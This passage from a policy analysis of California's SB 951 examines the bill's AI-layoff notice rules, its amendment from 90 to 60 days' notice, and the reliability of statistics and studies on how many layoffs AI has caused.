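The bill also barred covered employers from discharging an affected worker during the 90 days after giving notice. This would have stopped a company from announcing layoffs for September and then dismissing people in July on a pretext. But neither the February nor the March text made an exception for misconduct, so a company that caught an affected worker stealing in the first week would have had to keep that person for the rest of the 90 days. The Senate committee's staff suggested allowing dismissal for cause and reported that Reyes intended to extend the ban to employers of every size.

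The 90 days ran from the date the worker received the notice. If a company sent no notice, the period therefore never began and the ban did not apply. The company would still have owed back pay for the missing notice, but it could have dismissed people at once.

### Complaints and lawsuits

Workers, their representatives and local governments could sue, and the Labor Commissioner could investigate and issue citations, much as under Cal-WARN. A court could reduce the penalty for an employer that had investigated the matter reasonably and in good faith. Penalties the commissioner collected would have gone into a new fund, which could pay for enforcement once the Legislature released the money.

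The main addition to Cal-WARN's rules allowed anyone, including "third or uninterested parties", to report an employer to the commissioner. The person had to supply documents, and the bill's examples were public statements by company officials, shareholder reports and filings with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission.

This was a sensible answer to a problem in New York, where companies could tell investors about AI but leave the box on the state's form unmarked. Under SB 951, a union researcher or journalist who heard a chief executive credit AI for job cuts could have sent the transcript to the commissioner and asked why the company had given no notice. The transcript would have given the commissioner a reason to look at internal records, though it would not have proved that AI caused the layoffs, because executives may exaggerate AI's role to impress investors. This approach would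 have worked best against publicly traded companies. A firm of 40 people probably publishes no such transcripts, so a complaint about it would most likely have had to come from an insider with documents to share.

The $500 daily penalty was less well suited to the bill's purpose. Unlike Cal-WARN's penalty, which is for failing to notify government bodies, it was for failing to notify workers, who could already claim back pay. An employer that warned its workers but sent nothing to EDD would have faced no specified fine, although collecting data for the state was one of the bill's two main aims. This may have been a drafting error, as there were others in the same section. The February text tied the penalty to the section on bidding rights, which did not require a notice. The March amendments corrected that reference but left a similar mistake in the rule that waived the penalty for employers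 who paid what they owed within three weeks.

### Ninety days' notice, sixty days' back pay

Reyes lengthened the notice period to 90 days but kept Cal-WARN's 60-day limit on back pay. The April 2023 version of AB 1356 had raised both.

Because the bill required 90 days' notice but limited back pay to 60 days, breaking the law would sometimes have cost less than following it. For example, a firm of 400 that gave 30 workers full notice would pay them $384,000 for 90 calendar days, or about 64 working days. If it dismissed them without notice, it would owe $258,000, and the bill was meant to spare it the civil penalty if it paid within three weeks. Leaving aside benefits and legal costs, the firm would save $126,000 by skipping the notice but lose three months of the workers' labor. It would come out ahead if that labor was worth less than about a third of their wages. Under Cal-WARN, where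 the notice period and the limit are both 60 days, giving notice costs less as long as the workers produce anything of value.

When AI causes layoffs, employees' labor during the notice period may well be worth less than a third of their wages, because the software may already be doing their jobs. A company that planned ahead could avoid most of this cost by sending notices while it was still testing the system and needed its staff. Companies that installed the software first and decided on layoffs afterwards would have had the strongest incentive to skip the notice.

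The limit also gave employers no financial reason to provide a short warning instead of none. A company that gave no notice would have been 90 days short but owed only 60 days' back pay, the same as a company that gave 30 days' notice. Each day of notice would have reduced the amount owed only after the first 30. An employer that had already decided not to give the full 90 days could therefore have saved a month's wages by giving no notice instead of 30 days'.

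## How many layoffs AI was causing

Nobody has established how many layoffs AI caused. Reyes and the labor federation argued that people were already losing jobs to AI, and the committees that heard SB 951 between April and July 2026 gave legislators figures to support this. American employers attributed about 55,000 announced job cuts to AI in 2025 and 142,393 in the first eleven months of 2026, but these totals rely on employers' explanations, which may be wrong or self-serving. Payroll studies avoid that problem, and the best known found that employment had fallen among young people in jobs that AI can partly do. Other research suggests that slower hiring contributed more to this than layoffs did.

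### How Challenger counts AI layoffs

Most of the figures in the debate came from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers pay to help laid-off staff find new work. Every month it adds up the job cuts US employers announce and sorts them by the reason given. AI first appeared among the reasons in 2023, according to the firm's *Challenger Job Cut Report November 2025* (2025). The exchange company CME Group says in a guide to the report that it is based on state labor departments' data on mass layoffs. Notices like those under Cal-WARN therefore seem to supply some of the numbers, but the reasons must come mostly from company statements, since notices rarely include them.

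Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) gives the firm's overall totals for 2026, and Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) gives the cuts attributed to AI. The table also shows 2025 and the highest and lowest months of 2026.

| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 5% |
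| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

AI's share of announced job cuts rose more than fourfold, partly because employers announced fewer cuts for other reasons. The 2025 total included almost 294,000 cuts that Challenger attributed to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project. If employers had announced as many cuts in total in the first eleven months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025, AI's share would have been 12%.

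The monthly figures are too erratic to measure AI's effect on jobs. AI can't have replaced thirty times as many people in May as in October, so the swings probably come from the timing of a few large announcements. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and named AI among its reasons. Employers in Ohio, where the company is based, announced 15,790 cuts that month, up from 1,380 a year earlier, so Procter & Gamble probably accounts for most of them. If Challenger attributed the whole plan to AI, most of November's AI total consists of cuts that one company intends to make over the next four years.

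CME Group warns that the report does not separate immediate cuts from those planned far in the future, or layoffs from jobs that companies leave unfilled when workers leave. It also misses jobs eliminated in small batches. The count therefore includes some announced cuts that never become layoffs and omits many layoffs that do happen.

Challenger's AI category also seems to combine layoffs in which AI replaces workers with layoffs made to pay for AI, which SB 951 treated differently. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, as saying in April 2026 that whether or not individual jobs were being replaced by AI, "the money for those roles is". The category can therefore include layoffs like Oracle's, made to pay for AI infrastructure, which the March text of the bill was unlikely to cover. Some layoffs have both causes.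 The Assembly privacy committee cited a Reuters report that Meta planned layoffs both to offset its spending on AI infrastructure and to prepare for AI making its staff more efficient.

Even if the count is taken at face value, the cuts attributed to AI in 2026 equal less than 1% of US layoffs and discharges over the same period. Employers lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people in a typical month. Challenger counted 137,050 of the year's announced cuts in California. If AI's share of cuts there matched its national share, about 28,000 would be attributed to AI, though the real number could be higher because the state has a high concentration of technology companies.

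### How the figures grew in the retelling

The Assembly privacy committee told its members that AI "was responsible for" 54,836 announced layoffs in 2025. Challenger had counted the cuts for which employers cited AI, which is a weaker claim. The labor federation reported the same figure more carefully, but then told the Senate labor committee that nine companies, including Amazon, Intel, UPS and Citigroup, "all announced tens of thousands of AI-related job cuts" that year. If each had announced even 10,000, the total would have been 90,000, far more than the 55,000 the federation had just given for the whole country. Some of the cuts were abroad, but more likely the federation counted layoffs at companies that used AI as layoffs caused by AI.

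Amazon is a doubtful example of layoffs caused by AI. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2025 that that month's job cuts were about culture and not really driven by AI, at least not yet. When the company announced another 16,000 job cuts in January 2026, it said it wanted to make decisions faster.

The weakest statistic came from the Assembly labor committee, which told members in June that 80% of organizations piloting or deploying "autonomous business technology" had reduced their workforce in 2026. The committee took the figure from a website's tracker of AI layoffs. The figure doesn't show that the technology caused the reductions, and the committee gave no comparison with organizations that weren't using it. Large companies are the most likely to run such pilots, and many large companies cut some jobs in any year.

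### Goldman Sachs's 208,000

In December 2026 the Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs put the number of corporate layoffs attributed to AI at 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026. This figure is probably not independent confirmation of Challenger's count.

Challenger's total since 2023 was 214,218 by the end of November. Without November's 20,992, it was 193,226 through October, about 15,000 below Goldman's figure. For October alone, Goldman counted about 1,200 and Challenger 1,265. Goldman's count also starts in May 2023, when Challenger first recorded cuts for AI. These similarities suggest that the two draw largely on the same announcements, with Goldman adding some or classifying them differently. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Goldman has not explained its method.

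Both counts rely on companies' own statements, which matters more than the overlap between them. Lichtenberg notes that Goldman included a layoff only if the company announced it and named AI as the reason. Even if Goldman compiled its list from scratch, the list would repeat any exaggeration in those statements and omit companies that replaced people with AI without saying so.

### Block and Salesforce

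Supporters of the bill relied heavily on the examples of two companies whose executives had been unusually direct about AI. In February 2026, Jack Dorsey, head of the payments company Block, announced that it was cutting about 4,000 people, or 40% of its staff. He wrote that the business was strong and that AI tools, "paired with smaller and flatter teams", had changed what it meant to run a company.

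The federation described this as an explicit statement that Block would use AI to automate work. However, in the passage that the Assembly privacy committee quoted, Dorsey did not name any job that software had taken over, and a company can remove layers of management without AI. Block had also grown very quickly, from about 3,800 employees at the end of 2019 to nearly 13,000 four years later. Cutting 4,000 jobs left it with about 6,000 employees, over 50% more than before the pandemic. Block may have been undoing a hiring spree. Investors welcomed its explanation, and the share price jumped after the announcement.

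AI and earlier overhiring could both explain Block's layoffs, because AI tools may have made it easier for the company to shrink. The layoffs are therefore a good test of the bill's causation standard. Under the February text, which required notice if AI was a substantial part of the cause, Dorsey's post would have been strong evidence against Block if it had sent no notice. Under the March text, Block could have argued that it was mainly correcting its earlier overhiring.

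Salesforce, which sells business software, is a clearer example of AI replacing workers but a less clear example of layoffs. The federation told senators that the company had "laid off 4,000 customer support staff". Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, had said in 2025 that the support department had shrunk from 9,000 people to about 5,000 because AI agents were handling much of the work. The company said it no longer needed to fill vacant support jobs and had moved hundreds of employees to other departments. Layoffs therefore account for only some of the 4,000 jobs the department lost. Cal-WARN does not require notice for unfilled vacancies or transfers.

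Salesforce had a commercial reason to publicize the change because it sells the same AI agents to other companies. The accounts given to legislators also differ on how much the agents did. The federation wrote that AI did up to 50% of the company's work, while the Assembly labor committee wrote that AI agents handled half of customer interactions. Half of the interactions may be much less than half of the work if the agents handle the simple questions and people handle the rest.

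The Assembly labor committee also cited IBM, which eliminated 200 human resources jobs after automating answers to routine employee inquiries. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said the company's total employment rose because it spent the savings on programmers and sales staff. A count of AI layoffs would include the 200 lost jobs but not the new ones.

### A survey of managers who emphasize AI

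The evidence that companies exaggerate AI's role is not strong either. In the Resume.org survey of 1,000 hiring managers, 59% admitted emphasizing AI, but the survey has several weaknesses. The Assembly privacy committee also cited its findings that 55% of the companies expected layoffs in 2026 and that 44% of those named AI as a top driver.

Together, the last two figures imply that 24% of all the companies expected layoffs driven largely by AI. Lichtenberg reports, based on Census Bureau data, that only 25% of US workplaces were using AI in late 2026. The two groups differ, since most workplaces are small and hiring managers tend to work at larger ones. Even so, it is hard to believe that almost as many companies expected AI layoffs as were using AI.

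The survey's forecast was not very accurate either. Announced cuts fell by 41% in the first eleven months of 2026. Announced cuts are an imperfect test, because a company can lay off five people without announcing it, but surveys of this kind seem to produce high numbers regardless of how many layoffs occur. EconoTimes' *Survey* (2026) reported, alongside Challenger's falling totals, that another résumé website had found in November 2026 that 56% of managers expected cuts in early 2027.

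Resume.org sells help with job applications, and alarming surveys bring such companies publicity. The committee did not report how Resume.org recruited the managers. If they were volunteers from an online panel, the margin of error for a random sample of 1,000, about three percentage points, means little. The 59% figure is also ambiguous because a manager who emphasizes AI may be inventing a cause or stressing a real one. It therefore doesn't show that 59% of the layoffs in Challenger's count had nothing to do with AI. The survey is reasonable evidence that some managers choose their explanations to please an audience, but it doesn't reliably show how many do.

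### What payroll records show

Payroll records show who is employed, whatever the employer says. The most influential study to use them is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab. They obtained monthly records on millions of American workers from ADP, a large payroll company, and ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do. They then compared employment among workers of the same age in more and less exposed occupations, adjusting for events that affected a whole company.

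After late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell 13% relative to the least exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

The Senate labor committee gave legislators the 13% figure from a CNBC article, which described it as a fall in entry-level hiring. The study measured employment, which also depends on how many people leave. The 13% was a fall relative to employment in the least exposed occupations, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. If employment in those occupations had grown by 5%, employment in the most exposed ones would have shrunk by about 9%.

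Faisal reports that Stanford's August 2026 update put employment in highly exposed jobs about 19% lower for the same age group. If AI is the cause, one would expect the gap to widen as it did, because the technology improved a great deal over that year.

Other causes are possible. Adjusting for company-wide events accounts for a lost customer or a bad quarter, but not for a slump in one occupation across the economy. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many programmers during the pandemic stopped recruiting at about the time ChatGPT appeared. This could explain much of the fall among young programmers, but it is a weaker explanation for customer service, which had no comparable hiring boom.

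*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found that using chatbots had made no measurable difference to pay or hours in Denmark. The study surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI at 7,000 workplaces and linked their answers to government records. The data were precise enough to rule out average effects of more than a percent or two. But the records ended in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks on their own. An average across people with jobs could also hide a fall in the number of beginners.

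By August 2026, Goldman was finding effects in American data, but described them as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). The bank estimated that AI was reducing employment by a net 11,000 or so jobs a month in the industries it affected, and found that payrolls grew more slowly in the parts of the economy that used AI most. However, the heaviest users are computing and publishing firms, and the pandemic hiring boom and its reversal affected technology companies particularly strongly, so some of the slower growth might have occurred without AI.

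Goldman also pointed out that unemployment among young technology workers had risen above the rate for technology workers as a whole. This is weaker evidence of AI layoffs than it seems, because young people have higher unemployment than older workers in most fields.

Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor data company Lightcast, said in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that the data did not show AI replacing workers "en masse". This is consistent with the Stanford result, because workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI are a small part of the workforce, and even a large fall in their employment barely changes the national figures.

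### Asking firms directly

Central banks can also ask companies in confidence why they laid people off, when the companies don't have to impress investors. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed companies in its region in August 2025. About 1% of service firms said they had laid people off because of AI in the previous six months, down from 10% a year earlier. Many more firms had retrained staff to use AI.

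*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, reports a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted partly through panels that central banks run. More than 80% said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their company over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three. A 0.7% cut to the roughly 135 million jobs on private American payrolls would be nearly a million jobs, more than four times the total Challenger has attributed to AI since 2023.

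These answers are more credible than public announcements, but they are still opinions. An executive may not know what would have happened without AI, particularly if lower-level managers have asked for fewer new staff. Each small firm's answer also represents few jobs, so a few very large employers that cut heavily could affect the total more than the 80% that reported no change.

### Jobs that employers stop filling

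A company can shrink quickly without laying anyone off. Suppose a support department has 200 people, 60 of whom leave in a normal year. If the company installs a chatbot and hires no one to replace those who leave, the department is 30% smaller after a year. No one receives a layoff notice, and Challenger does not count the lost jobs unless the company announces the plan.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), by Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini, uses résumé and job-posting data covering 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. It identifies firms adopting generative AI by their job advertisements for people to integrate it. Junior employment at those firms fell relative to other firms, mainly because they hired fewer beginners rather than dismissed more. Firms that advertise such jobs may differ from others in many ways, so the comparison does not prove that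 AI caused the decline. But it suggests that a count of layoffs would miss most of the change.

The wider job market fits this account. Employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment was only 4% (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects this "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year. Employers announced 36% more hiring in 2026 than in 2025, but about 72% of the planned jobs were seasonal.

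Slow hiring has many causes, and hiring was already very slow before most companies used AI agents. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) found that planned hiring through November 2025 was the lowest since 2010, in a year of new tariffs and federal cuts. Few employers explain why they didn't advertise a job, so AI's effect on hiring is even harder to establish than its effect on layoffs.

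The people affected are also harder to find. A graduate who would have got a support job in 2022 and can't get one in 2026 has no former employer to send a notice. Many such people haven't earned enough to claim unemployment insurance, so they would be missing from the AI jobs dashboard that Newsom ordered in May 2026, which relies on insurance data. The hiring disruption notice was the only part of Reyes's bill aimed at these losses.

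Layoffs may become more important later. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman's Joseph Briggs found companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns, and that he now estimates AI could displace one in 11 workers. The bank's earlier estimates, which the Senate labor committee had quoted, were 6% to 7%. If the layoffs come in a recession, employers' explanations will be an even less useful guide to AI's role. A company could truthfully say that it cut 60 jobs because sales had fallen, even if software was the reason it never needed to fill them again.

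## The Senate cuts 90 days to 60, April to May 2026

The Senate passed SB 951 on May 20, 2026, by 28 votes to 9, with Democrats in favor and Republicans against. Reyes had amended the bill three times since its first hearing on April 8. The last amendments cut the notice period from 90 days to 60, the same as under Cal-WARN, and limited the bill to layoffs caused entirely by AI or other automation.

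The table shows the committee votes recorded by LegiScan and the main changes in the marked-up texts on CalMatters.

| Committee and vote | Amended text | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labor, Public Employment and Retirement: 3–1 on April 8 | April 9 | Employers could discharge affected workers for "reasonable and substantiated cause"; the ban on other discharges now covered employers of every size |
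| Privacy, Digital Technologies and Consumer Protection: 7–2 on April 20 | April 22 | The hiring disruption notice went to EDD and the local workforce board, no longer to local elected officials |
| Appropriations: 5–2 on May 14 | May 14 | 60 days' notice; a trigger of 25 workers in 30 days, with no 25% alternative; AI or automation had to be the whole cause and had to result in layoffs; union contracts could override the right of first bid; the hiring disruption notice went only to EDD |

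Most of the pressure for changes came from a coalition of employers' groups that included the California Chamber of Commerce and organizations of bankers, grocers, farmers, builders and technology companies. The labor committee's April analysis, available through CalMatters, summarizes the coalition's objections. Public employers raised separate objections, and the May text moved many school districts to a simpler annual report.

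### Routine software and transfers

The coalition argued that the bill regulated everyday uses of technology, such as payroll automation, workflow platforms and data analytics, whereas notice laws exist to deal with mass layoffs. The California Farm Bureau, a coalition member, titled its April update on SB 951 and McNerney's SB 947 *Bills Restricting Common Workplace Technologies Advance* (2026).

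This was an exaggeration for large employers. A company of 400 could have installed any software without sending a layoff notice, as long as it eliminated fewer than 25 jobs. The complaint was fairer for small employers. In a firm of four, replacing the only bookkeeper with payroll software would have required 90 days' notice. The California Landscape Contractors Association said its members would struggle to track and report such changes while also managing the right of first bid.

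Reyes dealt with this on May 14 by dropping the 25% trigger. The firm of 40 that replaced 10 customer service agents with a chatbot would no longer have owed a layoff notice, and neither would any employer with fewer than 25 workers.

The hiring disruption notice still had no minimum, so an employer would have had to notify EDD if AI led it to permanently stop hiring for a single job, even though it could have laid off 24 people because of AI without telling the state.

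The May text covered only eliminated positions "resulting in layoffs", which fully addressed the coalition's complaint about transfers. A bank that automated 30 clerks' jobs and moved all 30 clerks to its branches would no longer have had to send them layoff notices. EDD would also not learn from layoff notices about staff whom companies moved to other work, as Salesforce said it had done with hundreds of people.

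The coalition wanted the bill to cover only employees, but Reyes kept counting long-serving independent contractors toward the threshold of 25.

### Trade secrets

The coalition objected to disclosing details of the AI system, saying competitors could learn about a company's trade secrets, its relationships with suppliers and its plans for new products.

This objection is stronger for a company that has built its own software to price insurance or plan deliveries, because describing the tasks the software performs might reveal more than it would for a widely sold chatbot. A company that uses such a chatbot has little to hide, since customers can often tell which one it is.

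The list of May amendments included one to "Limit the disclosure of AI tools used in automation". Under the new text, employers would disclose the "specific category or type" of system instead of the system itself, but would still have to name the companies behind it. Describing a system as a customer service chatbot and naming its maker would often have been enough to identify the product. The amendments also increased disclosure in the hiring disruption notice, where employers had previously had to identify only the system, by requiring them to name the vendor too.

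In June the coalition told the Assembly labor committee that the disclosure rules were unchanged. It added that Cal-WARN does not make employers hand over financial records or projections when they blame a layoff on the economy. That is true, and a fair argument against requiring a "justification" for using AI. It is less persuasive as an argument against requiring employers to name the type of technology, because EDD could not have worked out which tools were replacing which jobs without that information.

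### Discharge and first bid

The April 9 amendments answered the coalition's complaint that the discharge ban protected misconduct. They allowed discharge for "reasonable and substantiated cause".

The bill did not define "substantiated cause". Stealing caught on video would presumably have qualified. It is less clear whether a company could have dismissed someone for slow work, or brought the layoffs forward because it had suddenly lost a customer. Most California employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. Workers who had received a notice would therefore have been harder to dismiss than colleagues who had not.

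The April amendments gave employers the exception they had asked for, but also removed the 100-worker minimum from the discharge ban, which brought many more employers under it. The May amendments shortened the ban to 60 days. They also dropped the 25% trigger, which excluded the smallest employers again.

The coalition called the right of first bid vague and said it would turn a law about notice into one about keeping and rehiring staff. It also feared that the right would make it harder to hire people with the specialized skills employers often need when they introduce new technology. The coalition's case was strong only if employers had to offer displaced workers the job, not just consider them first.

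Reyes did not settle the question in the Senate. The May text provided only that the right did not apply where it conflicted with a collective bargaining agreement. This protected union members whose contracts already ranked them by seniority, but most private employers in California have no such contract, so for them the right remained as vague as before.

### Lawsuits and outside complaints

The coalition expected the bill to cause a lot of litigation. It said the causation standard was so vague that employers would have to defend ordinary software decisions in court. It also objected that "third or uninterested parties" could file claims with the Labor Commissioner, and predicted that any speculative article about a company's use of AI would therefore lead to claims or threats of them.

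The bill was narrower than that, because it barred the commissioner from considering an outsider's report without supporting documents. Its list of acceptable documents was not exhaustive, so someone could have tried submitting a news article, but the commissioner would have had to decide whether the article supported the report. Even so, a company that had done nothing wrong might have had to spend money answering an investigation.

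The coalition's main evidence was a study of California's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA), which lets workers sue employers on the state's behalf over labor law violations. According to the coalition, the study found that PAGA claims and layoff notices were strongly correlated, and that businesses paid about $824 million in settlements in the 2022–23 fiscal year in cases where the two overlapped.

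The overlap does not show that layoff notices cause lawsuits. A company running out of money is more likely both to lay people off and to underpay them, so the same companies would appear in both sets of records even if no notice had ever led to a lawsuit. Large employers also send more notices and face more claims because they have more workers. The $824 million is the total for the overlapping cases, and the coalition did not say how much of it businesses would have paid anyway. A new duty in the Labor Code might well have given lawyers another violation to allege, but the figure is no basis for estimating what that would have cost.

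The Senate kept the rules on lawsuits and outside complaints, but the May amendments would have made claims harder to win by requiring plaintiffs to prove that AI was the only cause of the layoffs.

### The suspense file

On May 4 the Appropriations Committee voted 7–0 to place SB 951 on its suspense file, where it holds bills that would cost the state significant amounts of money. Once the committee has seen the likely cost of all of them, it decides at a single hearing which ones advance. Members vote quickly, and the public does not testify. A bill that stays on the file usually fails for the year, so its author has a strong reason to accept amendments before the hearing. The vote to place a bill on the file is procedural. Republican senators Kelly Seyarto and Megan Dahle voted to place SB 951 there, then voted against the bill ten days later.

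EDD expected to spend $1.8 million at the start and at least $400,000 a year afterwards, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026), the analysis for the May 4 hearing. EDD also warned that it might not be able to change its computer systems by January 1, 2027, when the bill was due to take effect. The Department of Industrial Relations, which includes the Labor Commissioner's office, had no estimate yet, but by May 14 it expected enforcement to cost more than $300,000 a year. Together the two departments would have spent at least $700,000 a year once the system was running, minus any penalties the state collected.

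These are small sums for a state government, but they were enough to send the bill to the suspense file. By August, after the Legislature had made the AI questions part of the ordinary Cal-WARN notice, EDD's estimate had fallen to about $10,000 upfront and $100,000 a year, according to the Assembly figures on CalMatters. Most of the original cost was probably for running a separate system.

The enforcement estimate rose to about $1.4 million a year. The Labor Commissioner's office expected to hire AI experts for long investigations into whether employers had stopped hiring because of AI and failed to report it. Layoff notices cover visible events that happen on a particular date, but an investigator looking into a hiring freeze has to establish why a company did not hire.

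### Why 90 days became 60

The coalition had asked in April for SB 951 to match Cal-WARN more closely, because some layoffs would fall under both laws. It wanted 60 days' notice, a minimum of 75 employees, notices with similar contents and no coverage of contractors. The California Manufacturers and Technology Association separately complained to the privacy committee about a "burdensome 90-day advance notice for relatively small impacts".

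The Senate Committee on Appropriations gave the official explanation for the cut in one line of an addendum, published on May 14 under the same title as its earlier analysis: "Align timelines for notice with existing California WARN Act". The line appears under "Author Amendments", which means that Reyes put the changes forward. The heading doesn't show who wanted them, since authors often negotiate privately with the committee's leaders, opponents and the governor's office before a suspense hearing, and may offer an amendment to keep the bill from failing.

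Cost is unlikely to explain the cut to 60 days. The revised addendum accounts for the amendments, but EDD's cost estimate stayed the same. The department needs the same website and staff to process a notice whether it arrives 60 or 90 days before the layoffs. Newsom's 2023 veto does not explain the cut either, since he had not objected to longer notice.

A concession to employers is more plausible, because they had asked for 60 days. They still opposed the bill in June, when the coalition called the shorter notice period and the stricter causation standard for hiring "modest improvements."

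The federation also continued to support the bill. It had said in April that advance notice would give workers and their communities time to prepare for a long period of unemployment, and in June it made almost the same argument for 60 days. It may have cared more about the data, which the cut did not affect, or decided that a weaker bill was better than none.

The committees' published analyses contain no evidence about what workers would lose with 30 fewer days of notice. The labor committee's staff wrote that advance notice "has proved effective" in giving people time to adjust, but cited no research and did not compare 60 days with 90.

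After the cut, SB 951 would no longer have given many workers earlier notice. Cal-WARN already entitled workers to 60 days' notice of a mass layoff at a covered establishment, so the bill would only have told them more about the reason. It still offered extra warning to people Cal-WARN left out, such as contractors, public employees and workers in layoffs of 25 to 49 people.

The shorter notice period fixed one flaw, because it matched the 60-day limit on back pay. The firm of 400 that replaced 30 people in accounts could no longer have saved money by skipping the notice. It would have paid the workers $258,000 either way, but they would have kept working during those 60 days only if it gave notice.

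The amendments also created a gap for companies that spread layoffs out. Reyes's original bill would have covered them because it counted job losses over 12 months. The May text kept the 12 months in its definition of technological displacement but required notice only when 25 or more workers were affected "during any 30-day period". The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026) summarized the trigger as 25 workers in 30 days. On that reading, a company could have replaced 24 people a month, or 288 a year, without sending a notice.

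### What "in whole" left covered

The March text applied to job losses caused "in whole or primarily" by AI or other automation. On May 14 Reyes deleted "or primarily", leaving "in whole" as the standard until the Assembly changed it. In its addendum, the committee said only that the amendments would modify the definition.

Read literally, the new standard would have covered almost no layoffs. Companies automate to save money, often when sales are weak or investors want higher profits, and an employer could have cited any of these as another cause. A more reasonable reading would treat saving money as the motive for using the software, not as a separate cause of the layoffs. Under that reading, the bill would have covered the firm of 400 if its sales were steady and it had no other reason to cut the accounts department.

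It would not have covered many layoffs in which AI was clearly the main cause. The company that cut 30 support jobs because of a chatbot and a lost customer could have argued that it owed no notice even if the chatbot accounted for 90% of the decision.

The definition referred to the elimination of "positions", which left unclear whether the test applied to each job or to the layoffs as a group. Suppose a company cuts 60 jobs, 30 because software now does the work and 30 because a contract has ended. If the test applies to each job, 30 of the losses are due entirely to software, and the company must give an AI notice. If it applies to the group, the layoffs have two causes and the company doesn't have to give an AI notice, although it might still have to give an ordinary Cal-WARN notice.

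The May text also kept the instruction to list layoffs "substantially due" to AI, which clashed even more with the trigger. A company with 25 job losses caused wholly by AI and 40 more caused substantially by it would have had to report all 65, but if only 24 had been caused wholly by AI, it would not have had to report any.

The standard also undermined the rule on outside complaints, which relied on executives' public statements. Executives rarely give AI as the only reason for a layoff, and Block and Procter & Gamble both gave other reasons too. If a union researcher had sent the commissioner either company's statement as evidence, it would also have supported the company's defense.

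New York had asked employers only whether automation contributed to their layoffs, and none had said yes. California would have asked them to report only layoffs caused entirely by AI. That would have been even easier for employers to avoid, and EDD's public database might have stayed almost empty however many people AI was replacing.

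## Whether earlier notice helps workers

Advance notice probably helps workers, as the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement assumed, mainly because it lets some of them move straight from one job to the next. The evidence for notice in general is reasonably good, but no study isolates the effect of the extra 30 days that the Senate cut from SB 951, and none covers layoffs caused by AI.

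### Looking for work while still employed

*The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (2023) reports that workers who lost their jobs earned 24% less than similar workers a year later, and still 8% less after ten years. About 13% had no earnings at all a year after the job loss, compared with 3% of the similar workers. If the gap narrowed steadily, the total loss over the ten years would be roughly a year and a half's pay. An extra month on the payroll replaces little of that, so notice can make a large difference only if it also helps people find better jobs or spend less time out of work.

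An employer usually knows about a layoff before its staff do, but it has little reason to tell them unless the law requires it. People who know they are leaving may work less hard or leave early, and the employer gains nothing if they find good jobs elsewhere. *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency* (Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2024) presents an economic model of this problem. Under a notice law, an employer in the model can give notice and accept lower output, pay the worker to go without notice, or postpone the layoff.

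If notice would cost the employer more than it is worth to the worker, the two can agree on a payment instead, which limits the harm a notice law can do. Postponing layoffs instead of paying is wasteful because it keeps people in jobs that no longer need doing when they could be working elsewhere.

Some also argue for making layoffs more expensive. According to the Cato Institute's *Why WARN Plant Closing Legislation*, supporters say employers don't pay the full cost of a layoff, because their unemployment insurance taxes rise by less than the benefits their former workers receive and the local community bears other costs. Critics reply that anything that raises labor costs drives jobs overseas. Reyes's original bill was open to a version of this objection, because a company that replaced 60 people with software would have owed 90 days' notice, while one that moved the same work abroad would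 generally have owed 60 days.

### Sweden's longer notice for workers over 55

Many Swedish union agreements give private-sector white-collar workers an extra six months' notice if they are over 55 and have ten years' service. Cederlöf and colleagues used this rule to study workers aged 52 to 58 whose employers notified them of layoffs between 2005 and 2016. Workers just under and just over 55 are otherwise similar, so a jump in their outcomes at that age is probably due to the longer notice.

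Not everyone over 55 qualified, and some employers paid severance instead. On average, workers just over 55 got 2.6 months more notice, on top of about 6.7 months, and extra severance worth about half a month's pay. They stayed with their old employer 1.3 months longer and spent nearly 1.3 months less without work.

Workers with longer notice did not start new jobs any sooner after receiving notice, but they had a shorter gap between jobs, and their new jobs paid about 3% more. They took a pay cut of 6.1% when they moved, compared with 9.3% for workers with shorter notice. The difference in pay disappeared within two years, apparently because the workers with shorter notice moved again sooner to better jobs.

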